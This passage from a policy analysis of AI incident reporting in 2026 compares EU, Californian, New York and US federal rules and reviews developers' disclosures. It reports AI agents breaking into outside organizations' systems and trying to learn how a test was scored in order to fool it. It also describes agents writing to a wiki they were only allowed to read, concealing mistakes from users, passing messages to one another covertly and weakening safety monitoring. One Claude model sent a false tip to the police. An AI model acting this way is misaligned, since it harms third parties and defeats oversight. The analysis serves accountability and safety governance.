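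*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) calls the Commission's response an investigation. Hardwareluxx describes only requests for information and adds that the Commission had not found a violation or imposed a penalty. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 29, less than four weeks after it gained enforcement powers. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but one set of requests covered much the same subjects as the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may well be the same.

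A formal request obliges a company to produce documents showing that it is complying with the Act, and the Commission can fine a company that ignores the request or gives misleading answers. If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model, demand corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

These powers explain much of the difference between how the Commission and California responded. The Commission could ask questions to check compliance without first deciding that the breach was reportable. California's Office of Emergency Services can review the reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand information about an event below the threshold. The office that was supposed to learn from incidents had the weakest powers, although the lawsuit shows that California wasn't necessarily more lenient.

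### Models that are still in testing

It is also uncertain whether European law required OpenAI to report the breach. The breach didn't clearly cause any of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance isn't binding.

The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model is released, but not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore doubt the Act applies to the summer's incidents. But a Commission official told Euronews that it could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market.

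The official's position makes sense as policy. The usual reason for exempting laboratory tests is that they don't affect outsiders, which is no longer true once an agent is inside another company's servers. But the exemption depends on the stage of development, and OpenAI had not meant to run a test in real-world conditions. The exemption may be easier to overcome for one of the two models involved, because a Politico account quoted in the California Assembly's paper describes that model as already released.

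Developers usually have more capable models inside the company than the ones they sell, and they may run them with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did in this test. If pre-release testing is exempt, the law's coverage of these models is weakest before release, when outsiders know the least about them.

### What Washington requests

No federal law clearly requires American companies to report incidents like the Hugging Face breach. On October 16, 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The practices use terms that begin with "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

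National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. A control near miss falls short of a control incident but makes the risk of one imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

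Suppose an engineer discovers that a test machine meant to be isolated is connected to the internet. This is a near miss if no agent has used the connection, but it is an incident if an agent has used it to get around the operator's restrictions, even if nobody outside the company was affected. The Hugging Face breach was an incident under this definition, although it fell below California's threshold.

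"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent follows instructions that a hacker hid in a web page, the guidance does not treat this as the main cause of a control incident. The distinction is useful to engineers because a model that obeys the wrong person needs a different remedy from one that exceeds its task unprompted. It is less useful to the target, who may be unable to tell the two apart. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security executive makes the related complaint that the guidance is written for the companies that train and test agents and leaves out the organizations those agents break into.

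Much of the guidance is about learning from incidents. Companies should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, look for root causes, and check that monitoring and shutdown controls work before restarting. They should meet any legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they can also voluntarily tell NIST's AI center and the NSA about control incidents and near misses, and should publish details as early as feasible where appropriate.

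NIST doesn't regulate AI developers, so its role looks a little like that of NASA, which collects safety reports from pilots but doesn't regulate them. But pilots who report to NASA also have the FAA's promise of leniency. An AI developer that follows voluntary guidance can still be sued by a state attorney general or an injured company.

The White House has been more demanding. Early in October its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The next day the three agencies published their guidance. The White House was therefore demanding immediate disclosure, without a statute or a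 finished procedure, while other agencies were inviting developers to share information voluntarily.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now owned by SpaceX) have also made voluntary commitments on internal controls and audits, by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. On December 3, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

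By December 4, Congress had passed none of the three main bills on frontier AI, which the AI policy publication Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Companies would find it harder to conceal incidents from the evaluators, but the liability would raise the financial cost of reporting them honestly.

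Under California's law, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal rules, or even a guidance document, whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer could then choose to follow those standards instead, and would violate California law if it failed to meet them. In principle, voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on the companies that choose it. The October guidance would be a weak candidate for designation because it lets companies decide whether to share control incidents.

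### Near misses, investigators and safe harbors

GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, proposed a different set of rules a month before the federal guidance appeared. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published on September 18, 2026, argues that the public had learned of recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, hacked companies and the developers' own announcements, while mandatory reporting had contributed little. It recommends that governments

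- make companies report near misses;
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to that agent;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- try out safe harbors for candid, early reports;
- require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and make sure that the lessons reach the whole industry.

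The second item would close the gap for models in testing. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Near misses are harder to handle because models attempt to cheat on difficult tests so often that a duty to report every attempt could overwhelm a small office. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most events and rapid ones only for the most severe. They also want regulators to be able to revise the list of reportable events, since an event that was surprising last year may no longer be informative. A revisable list would suit the uncertainty that Sabel and colleagues describe better than a fixed definition does, but it gives the regulator wide discretion, which Hurwitz and Manne identify as a legal weakness.

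The case for independent investigations is stronger. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the Hugging Face breach, but they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or the quality of its response. A company that chooses what its investigators may look at can keep them away from its mistakes. The Norwegian regulator's report on the Deepsea Bollsta incident was more useful than the account from Equinor, the operator, partly because Equinor couldn't limit what the regulator examined.

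Safe harbors are the most contested item. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, suggested protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. It also suggested a deposit that developers would pay on joining and get back gradually if they took part in good faith. The deposit works like a fine paid in advance, but someone still has to find out when a company has withheld a report.

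Hoefer explains that companies might want protection because a candid report sets out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The objection is that protection weakens accountability, and the Southwest case shows that this can happen in practice. Among AI incidents, the objection is stronger when there is a victim. If a safe harbor barred lawsuits, Hugging Face could not sue OpenAI for any harm from an incident that OpenAI had reported.

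Kaplow and Shavell's condition suggests which incidents should qualify for leniency. An agent that breaks into another company may well leave traces there, and Hugging Face detected its own breach, so silence is risky for the developer even without leniency. When an agent escapes its restrictions but never leaves the developer's computers, outsiders have almost no chance of finding out, so a government would give up very little deterrence by forgiving companies that report such events promptly. A sensible trial would protect companies from regulatory fines for internal near misses if they report them and fix the cause, while leaving victims of outside breaches free to sue. Some companies may still stay silent to protect their reputations or trade secrets.

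### How much collaboration the rules require

Compared with the full cycle of incident reporting that Sabel and colleagues describe, from finding the root cause to redesign, the state laws are mostly fixed rules applied to a new subject. A legislature has defined the reportable event and set a deadline and a fine, and a company can comply fully by filing a few sentences.

The safety frameworks are closer to experimentalist regulation. Large developers write their own plans for managing catastrophic risk and must follow them and review them at least once a year. But SB 53 doesn't require a developer to revise its framework after an incident, so the planning and the reporting are hardly connected. An incident might also reveal that a company broke its own framework. That violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which the law doesn't reduce for companies that come forward.

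European law goes somewhat further. Article 55 requires companies to report possible corrective measures as well as the incident, and the code of practice calls for a root cause analysis from its signatories. But GovAI points out that the EU system doesn't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons among developers.

That is the largest gap in all four laws. A developer that discovers a new way for agents to escape has to tell only the government, if anyone, so other developers may not hear about it. California's yearly summary goes to the governor and the legislature, with the details anonymized and aggregated. This fits the aim of SB 53, which according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) is to produce evidence for future policy. Such a system may teach lawmakers a good deal without showing engineers how to prevent the next breach.

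Federal guidance comes much closer to cooperative reporting, covering near misses, root causes and repairs, but it is voluntary. NIST also plans a group in which organizations can exchange lessons, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A company already good at investigating its failures could adopt all of this fairly easily, but companies that are bad at it or have something to hide can decline.

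Who receives the reports may also discourage candor. Few of the reporting systems that Wei and Heim reviewed combine learning with punishment, but Illinois will send every incident report to its attorney general, the only official who can sue under the law. The EU's AI Office also combines the two roles. Combining them may be reasonable for deaths and other severe harm, where the public wants someone held responsible, but it would be a poor way to collect reports of near misses.

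The order of events only partly fits the prediction that a duty to collaborate tends to follow a catastrophe. California legislated before any AI disaster, and earlier than Wansley's account of regulatory delay would suggest, but it set the threshold so high that the law mostly applies only after one. The incidents of 2026, none of which had killed anyone, then led to federal guidance, a White House demand and proposals for stronger laws within about four months.

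New York may be the first place to make these ideas mandatory. Its new office opens on January 1, 2027, with power to write rules. According to PolicyRisk, a service that summarizes legislation, the office can require follow-up reports after incidents and plans for sharing information. If it requires developers to explain what they changed and warn one another, New York will have something close to a duty to collaborate. If it collects only the few sentences that California does, the only difference will be that New York receives them 12 days sooner.

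## What AI developers disclosed in 2026, when and to whom

No law clearly required American AI developers to report most of the incidents that became public in 2026, so the companies largely decided what to reveal, to whom and how soon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the people affected fairly soon after it found each incident. Google told the public about its own only when a newspaper asked. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed one incident promptly and chose not to disclose another.

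### Seven incidents and their dates

Hugging Face caught the July intrusion itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 19, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged odd activity on the company's own network. Staff connected it to Hugging Face on July 20, and the company admitted its part on July 21. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the full sequence. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity. The team did discover it on OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion into its own.

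Other OpenAI agents had used a dormant German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard for part of the spring. The Brussels Times reported that they had permission to read the site but not to write on it. Four outside researchers reconstructed what had happened. ABC Color gives their count as 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between May 11 and July 2. Other outlets give about 17,000 posts or 18,000 messages, perhaps because they counted different things. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

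In June, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on skin medicines gained unauthorized access to an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

Anthropic's largest disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes how the company searched its own records of 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems. The models were doing hacking exercises that Irregular, an outside testing firm, helped to run. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did.

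Hoefer describes two episodes that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa form sent 20 incomplete applications to the real State Department website, and a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, also during one of Irregular's tests. Google told reporters that the model stopped in each case once it identified the target as real, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*.

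| Incident | Who found it | Developer knew | Affected party told | Authorities told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | July 20, with warning signs from late May | Knew of the breach already; learned of OpenAI's role by July 21 | Law enforcement by July 16, from Hugging Face; European Commission before July 21, from OpenAI | July 16 (the breach); July 21 (OpenAI's role) |
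| OpenAI agents on a German wiki, May 11 to July 2 | Outside researchers, though OpenAI officials also knew | Before September; exact date unclear | Unclear | European Commission by September 7 | September 4 |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal, June | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | By August 12 | September 10 | Same email; prime minister's office nine days later | September 24 |
| Claude models at three organizations, from April | Anthropic, reviewing old runs | July 24 | July 27; one organization later | European Commission before July 30 | July 30 |
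| Claude's visa applications, May and August | Anthropic | By early October | By early October | Same | Early October |
| Claude's false police tip, July | Anthropic | Late September | Early October | Same | Early October |
| Gemini at three companies, May | Irregular | Late July | Date not disclosed | Date not disclosed | September 18 |

Sources disagree most about the date of the Medicare breach. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated it to July 18, while EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that he said June 18. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), government documents date it to early on the morning of June 19, Australian time. That was still June 18 in the United States, so the July date is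 probably an error.

### Noticing took longer than telling

In most of these cases, the developer took longer to notice the incident than to report it. Anthropic's earliest break-ins happened in April, and it found them in late July. It told its first victims within three days and the public three days after that. The Philadelphia police complained that the false tip took roughly two months to detect and report, and most of that time was detection. A 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's would not shorten detection, because the 72 hours start only when the company has reason to believe that an incident happened.

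The victims were no quicker to notice the break-ins. Neither of the first two organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed theirs, and Australia's security agencies also missed theirs. Hugging Face did notice, but it is a technology company, and the attack on it was large and lasted several days.

OpenAI took up to eight weeks to notice the Medicare incident, which is partly understandable because the review covered billions of training and test runs. After logging the incident, it took another 29 days to tell the Australians, and the size of the review is a poor excuse for that delay. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI accepted in its apology that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first.

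OpenAI had also missed a chance to prevent the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. When agents' activity knocked out an internal service in July, the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the messages or grasp what they meant. They repaired the service and restarted the tests, and about a week after the outage agents were inside Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), this was one of several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Unlike United's warning before the Dulles crash, which stayed within the airline, OpenAI's never got beyond one team, so a rule requiring companies to share warnings with each other would not have spread it.

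### One disclosure set off other searches

OpenAI's admission on July 21 prompted at least two other companies to look for similar incidents. Anthropic says it began its review in response. It started on July 23, suspended its hacking tests the same day, and had identified all three break-ins by July 24. Irregular, which tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. OpenAI also went back through its own records and found the Medicare breach.

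Anthropic had held the relevant records for up to three months. Neither it nor Irregular knew that the test machines were connected to the internet, so nobody had a reason to search for real victims until a competitor described some. This is good evidence for Sabel and colleagues' view that companies working under uncertainty need to learn about each other's failures to find their own. It also shows that a firm does not always learn from its own incidents, because Anthropic had the records without realizing what they contained.

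Anthropic's decision to publish is harder to explain. If its victims hadn't noticed and no law clearly required a report, Kaplow and Shavell's condition implies that it would stay silent. But Irregular knew about the break-ins and worked for three competitors, so the chance of exposure was higher than it looked. Going second was also less damaging than going first, because Anthropic could present its incidents as milder than OpenAI's. It did so by arguing that they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. Its oldest model had carried on after recognizing that the target was real, but Anthropic pointed out that its newest model had stopped at that point, while cautioning against drawing conclusions from three cases.

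Less calculating motives may also have mattered. After outside investigators published their findings on Hugging Face, Ethan Perez, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that the right response was "to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us." Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the remark, which reads as a competitor's clear acknowledgment that AI developers' reputations depend on one another. Anthropic also urged other developers to search their own records.

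However, developers decided whether to publish incidents separately from whether to search for them. Google received its warning at about the same time as Anthropic found its own incidents, but told the public nothing for about seven more weeks.

### When outsiders forced disclosure

Outsiders clearly forced two of the seven disclosures. The Gemini break-ins became public because of questions from The Wall Street Journal, and the wiki episode because of the four researchers. In a third case, which is not in the table, OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after third parties had reported it, according to a Reuters story in The Standard (2026).

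In the Hugging Face case, the victim published first and had already gone to law enforcement, so the incident was known before OpenAI disclosed its involvement, but OpenAI came forward within a day of making the connection. The other four disclosures began with the developer, although the prime minister announced the Medicare case.

Both companies that kept quiet gave reasons. Google didn't consider its incidents misalignment, meaning behavior at odds with what the developer intended, because the model stopped once it understood what it was doing. It also said the break-ins hadn't harmed the three companies, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because the three companies hadn't invited the attempts,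 as companies that offer bounties do.

OpenAI said that the wiki episode was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. If companies didn't report behavior that resembled earlier cases, they would leave out some of the most useful reports. When a failure happens again, as at Equinor, other companies learn that it is common or that the first remedy didn't work.

We can't infer from these proportions how often companies need to be pushed to disclose incidents, because no table would include an incident that no company volunteered and no outsider discovered.

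### Governments usually heard before the public

Where the dates are known, the developers told a government before they told the public. European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them privately before going public in July, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the American government. A spokesperson said in Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* that Google had also notified the authorities. In the wiki case, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report but declined to say when, so it may have arrived only after the researchers published.

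The Medicare case showed that an early notice can still achieve little. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2:42 a.m. on September 10. OpenAI had sent it to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency opened it until the following afternoon. Staff confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of it nine days after the email. Ministers weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave a technical briefing on September 22.

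Albanese called both the delay and the way OpenAI notified the government unacceptable. His criticism was fair, but 14 of the 43 days between OpenAI's internal record and the public announcement came after the government received the company's email. Some of that time went to closing the flaw, which is a good reason to hold back details. The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. Officials who receive a report in confidence can have their own interest in controlling when the news becomes public.

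Once OpenAI had decided to apologize, it disclosed more than the breach, describing its agents' activity on the websites of four Australian agencies. At one, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents had tried and failed to get around access controls, and the material they downloaded appeared to be public already. A company following only the reporting laws would have had no reason to disclose this near miss.

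### OpenAI's rules for publishing its own cases

OpenAI promised a disclosure policy the day after the researchers published their report on the wiki, and released it on September 16 with six case reports. Under the policy, any employee can flag an incident, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams investigate and decide whether to publish it. The company can publish before it fully understands the behavior. The policy also has a separate category for complex investigations that involve third parties, which would have included the Hugging Face case.

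The first six reports covered models that concealed mistakes from users, left instructions for future versions of themselves, and used websites or software repositories to pass information to each other. The oldest case dated from October 2025. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16, most of them from May or June.

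Publishing unexplained cases is the framework's best feature, because a company that waits for a full explanation, as OpenAI did with the Australians, may warn others too late. On October 20, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Other developers could check for the same behavior without waiting for OpenAI to explain it.

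OpenAI has discretion over almost everything else. Its teams decide what counts as misalignment and which cases to publish, and no outsider reviews the cases they reject. OpenAI acknowledged that the first reports were not comprehensive, did not reflect the full severity of the incidents covered, and should not be read as evidence of how often such behavior occurs. It presented the framework as a first step toward common standards for what developers should disclose.

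Norway's well incident task force also publishes only a few cases, but people from other companies help choose them. If OpenAI's safety teams decline to publish an employee's case, the employee has no neutral body like NASA to send it to, since California's whistleblower protection covers only the most serious dangers.

### Letting investigators in

OpenAI voluntarily let outsiders study the Hugging Face breach. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment and that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, according to a summary by Redwood's Greenblatt (2026).

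OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only July 7 to July 13, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. That excluded the warning signs in May and June and the week after July 13, when agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI drew on the investigation for its 37-page report, but didn't show the investigators that report before publication or ask them to confirm it.

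They also couldn't run experiments on the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. They had too little time to read all the transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out roughly 5 percent of the agents' activity. They could not rule out that this model had misled them.

Critics commenting on the LessWrong version of the investigation thought the team was too small and its questions too narrow. One argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the investigators next time. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had originally offered two days and twice invited the team back when it needed more data.

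The findings suggest that the investigators had real freedom, because they are more disturbing than OpenAI's original account. OpenAI's first statement had described agents looking for test solutions at Hugging Face. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the required answers, and that most of those that joined the attack were trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. But the agreed scope still kept the investigators from examining what OpenAI knew beforehand, which is what a court or regulator would most want to know.

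Standing access could solve part of this problem, because a company can less easily choose which week outsiders examine if they are already on site. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

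Formally, METR has more freedom at Anthropic than any of the four has at OpenAI, but OpenAI admits a wider range of specialists on these terms. The requests for delay are worth monitoring because a warning about a new hazard is most useful to other developers in its first few days.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR's position is less secure, because an AI developer can end a voluntary agreement but a bank can't send its examiners away. Outsiders with enough time still find problems. METR's *Updates* (2026) describes a METR employee and a Redwood employee spending three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring, and a METR employee doing the same at Anthropic in March. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses without an agent first having to attack somebody.

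### Three researchers and two accounts

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

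The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Both could be partly true. A company that gives outside evaluators access still has secrets to protect, and an employee who works with those evaluators may honestly misjudge what can be shared.

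The effect on reporting depends more on what the remaining staff believe than on who was right. OpenAI's framework relies on employees to flag incidents, and its outside assessors need employees to answer awkward questions. As in the federal rail trial, a promise of protection helps only if employees trust it. If OpenAI's researchers now check with a lawyer before speaking to METR, the embedded assessors will learn less than their access should allow. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell assessors.

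### What candor costs

California's lawsuit, which the Los Angeles Times dates to November 16, rests on the claim that OpenAI could have foreseen the Hugging Face attack. Whether that claim holds depends partly on what the company knew beforehand. In August, OpenAI had published an account of the signs its staff saw in May. Hoefer had warned that candid reports could be used against companies in this way.

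Admitting its role in the attack probably added little to OpenAI's risk of a lawsuit. Hugging Face had already detected the attack and gone to law enforcement, so OpenAI's role might well have come out anyway. Outsiders had little chance of learning the details about May, however, unless OpenAI published them or a court forced it to. A lawyer at another developer might reasonably advise the company to admit only what the victim already knows. If companies follow that advice, engineers elsewhere will hear about attacks but not about the warnings that preceded them.

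Criminal law has so far caused more concern than punishment. Australia's inquiry will consider whether OpenAI could face charges. In the United States, the main computer crime statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. Fischer and Presta think this requirement is hard to apply when an agent acted on its own. Without civil suits, a developer whose agents broke into another company's systems might therefore face no legal consequence. Platformer argues that technology companies are more likely to improve their products when they can be sued, so removing that risk altogether would also have a drawback.

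OpenAI also gained some goodwill by being candid. On the day of the admission, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, and the two companies investigated the breach together. The Australian government was much angrier about a smaller breach, after waiting a month for an email about it.

### Why a quiet developer may only look safer

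Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026. Google had known since late July, but the break-ins did not become public until September 18. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) noted that Google had until then been one of the only developers not to disclose a lapse. Its record therefore appeared to be one of the cleanest in the industry, and a ranking of developers by disclosed incidents that August would have favored Google because it had not disclosed its own.

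OpenAI has the longest list of published cases. It may have had the most incidents, but it also searched an enormous number of records, adopted a policy of publishing, and attracted reporters and researchers who looked for more. The number of cases isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Other evidence suggests the problem is general. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants developers to log such events systematically. Platformer cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which every model tried to cheat at least sometimes.

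Anthropic's July report comes closest of these disclosures to a measured rate, because it gives both the number of runs searched and the number that led to a break-in. Six of 141,006 runs did, or about one in 23,500. But Anthropic searched only its hacking tests, and only for models that reached the internet and broke into something. The review was not designed to find the visa applications that one of Anthropic's models had begun sending to the State Department before the report came out.

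## Sharing among AI companies and the position of smaller developers

Anthropic began searching its records for break-ins two days after OpenAI publicly admitted to one, and says the admission prompted the search. The two companies already had a private way to warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about AI risks. These exchanges are confidential, so members may have shared an earlier warning without outsiders hearing of it.

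### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

In testimony to Congress in June, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), named its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum started in July 2023 with a mandate that included sharing safety information. It then spent a year working out with members' experts and lawyers what the companies could tell each other, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

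The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or harmful material that someone has planted in its training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models, including who the attackers might be and how they work;
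- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The agreement also limits what members can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For example, a company that receives a rival's collection of jailbreaks can train its own model to resist them, but can't use the collection to make a more attractive product. This should make companies less afraid of giving away proprietary information, though a company would have trouble proving that a rival had broken the rule.

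By February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of security flaws and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions about biology and hacking that could be asked for harmless or harmful purposes. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete safety improvements at member companies, but has not said how many reports members made or who made them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all six members contribute or whether one or two supply most of the information, as models of free riding would predict.

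### Why attackers are easier to discuss than failures

Most of the Forum's examples concern outsiders attacking a model, and the rest concern what a model might be able to do. None involves a failure by a member's own systems or staff. A member could probably share such an incident under the heading of model autonomy, but the agreement is voluntary.

Blame is one reason for the difference. Jailbreaks, like the bird strikes that airlines report freely, are seldom one company's fault. Every developer's model has them, and a trick that works on one often works on others. An account of agents escaping from a test is riskier for the company that writes it, because it may show what its engineers knew and what they failed to do.

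A small extension of the reporting condition makes the difference clearer. Suppose that telling other members brings a company a benefit b, perhaps because they will return the favor, and that the information would cost it k if it became public. Assume, pessimistically, that anything a company tells five rivals eventually gets out. If the information had a probability p of coming out anyway, sharing pays when

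b ≥ (1 − p)k.

To use invented figures, if a jailbreak would cost a company $100,000 in embarrassment and has an even chance of becoming public anyway, sharing it is worthwhile if the benefit is at least $50,000. For an internal failure that would cost $10 million in lawsuits and lost customers and has a one-in-ten chance of coming out anyway, the benefit would have to be at least $9 million. The condition may also explain why a company that sees its agents behaving oddly on its own network, as OpenAI did in May, would be slow to tell its rivals.

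Companies find it even easier to discuss attempts to copy their models. In 2026 some of the leading companies exchanged information about outsiders who train their own models on a stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation. A cheap copy of OpenAI's model competes with Anthropic's too, so both companies gain by stopping it. The copy may also lack the original's safeguards, which is a safety reason to share information, but the commercial motive would be enough by itself. Smaller developers have reason to be wary of this exchange, because distillation is one of the cheapest ways to catch up.

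Some people in the industry accept that companies share responsibility for each other's failures. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. His first remedy, however, was to bring in outside evaluators with employee-like access, who would report incidents and examine how companies train their models. Companies are unlikely to let competitors examine their training methods, so a trusted third party may be the only way to share this kind of information.

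### What the Forum wants from reporting laws

The Forum published its brief in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach. It distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a specific event. On reporting, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that

- definitions of a reportable incident be precise, with input from the companies that will have to report;
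- near misses and less serious incidents go mainly through voluntary channels;
- taking part in an information-sharing group not trigger a legal duty to report;
- deadlines leave enough time for a thorough analysis.

The recommendation about information-sharing groups is sensible but incomplete. If telling the Forum about a flaw meant having to tell a regulator too, company lawyers would soon advise staff to tell the Forum less. But companies could also end up sharing problems with the group that regulators never hear about. The American nuclear industry's institute addresses this by making sure that defects its members already had to report reach the regulator. Taking part in a group needn't create a new duty to report, but companies should still have to meet their existing duties.

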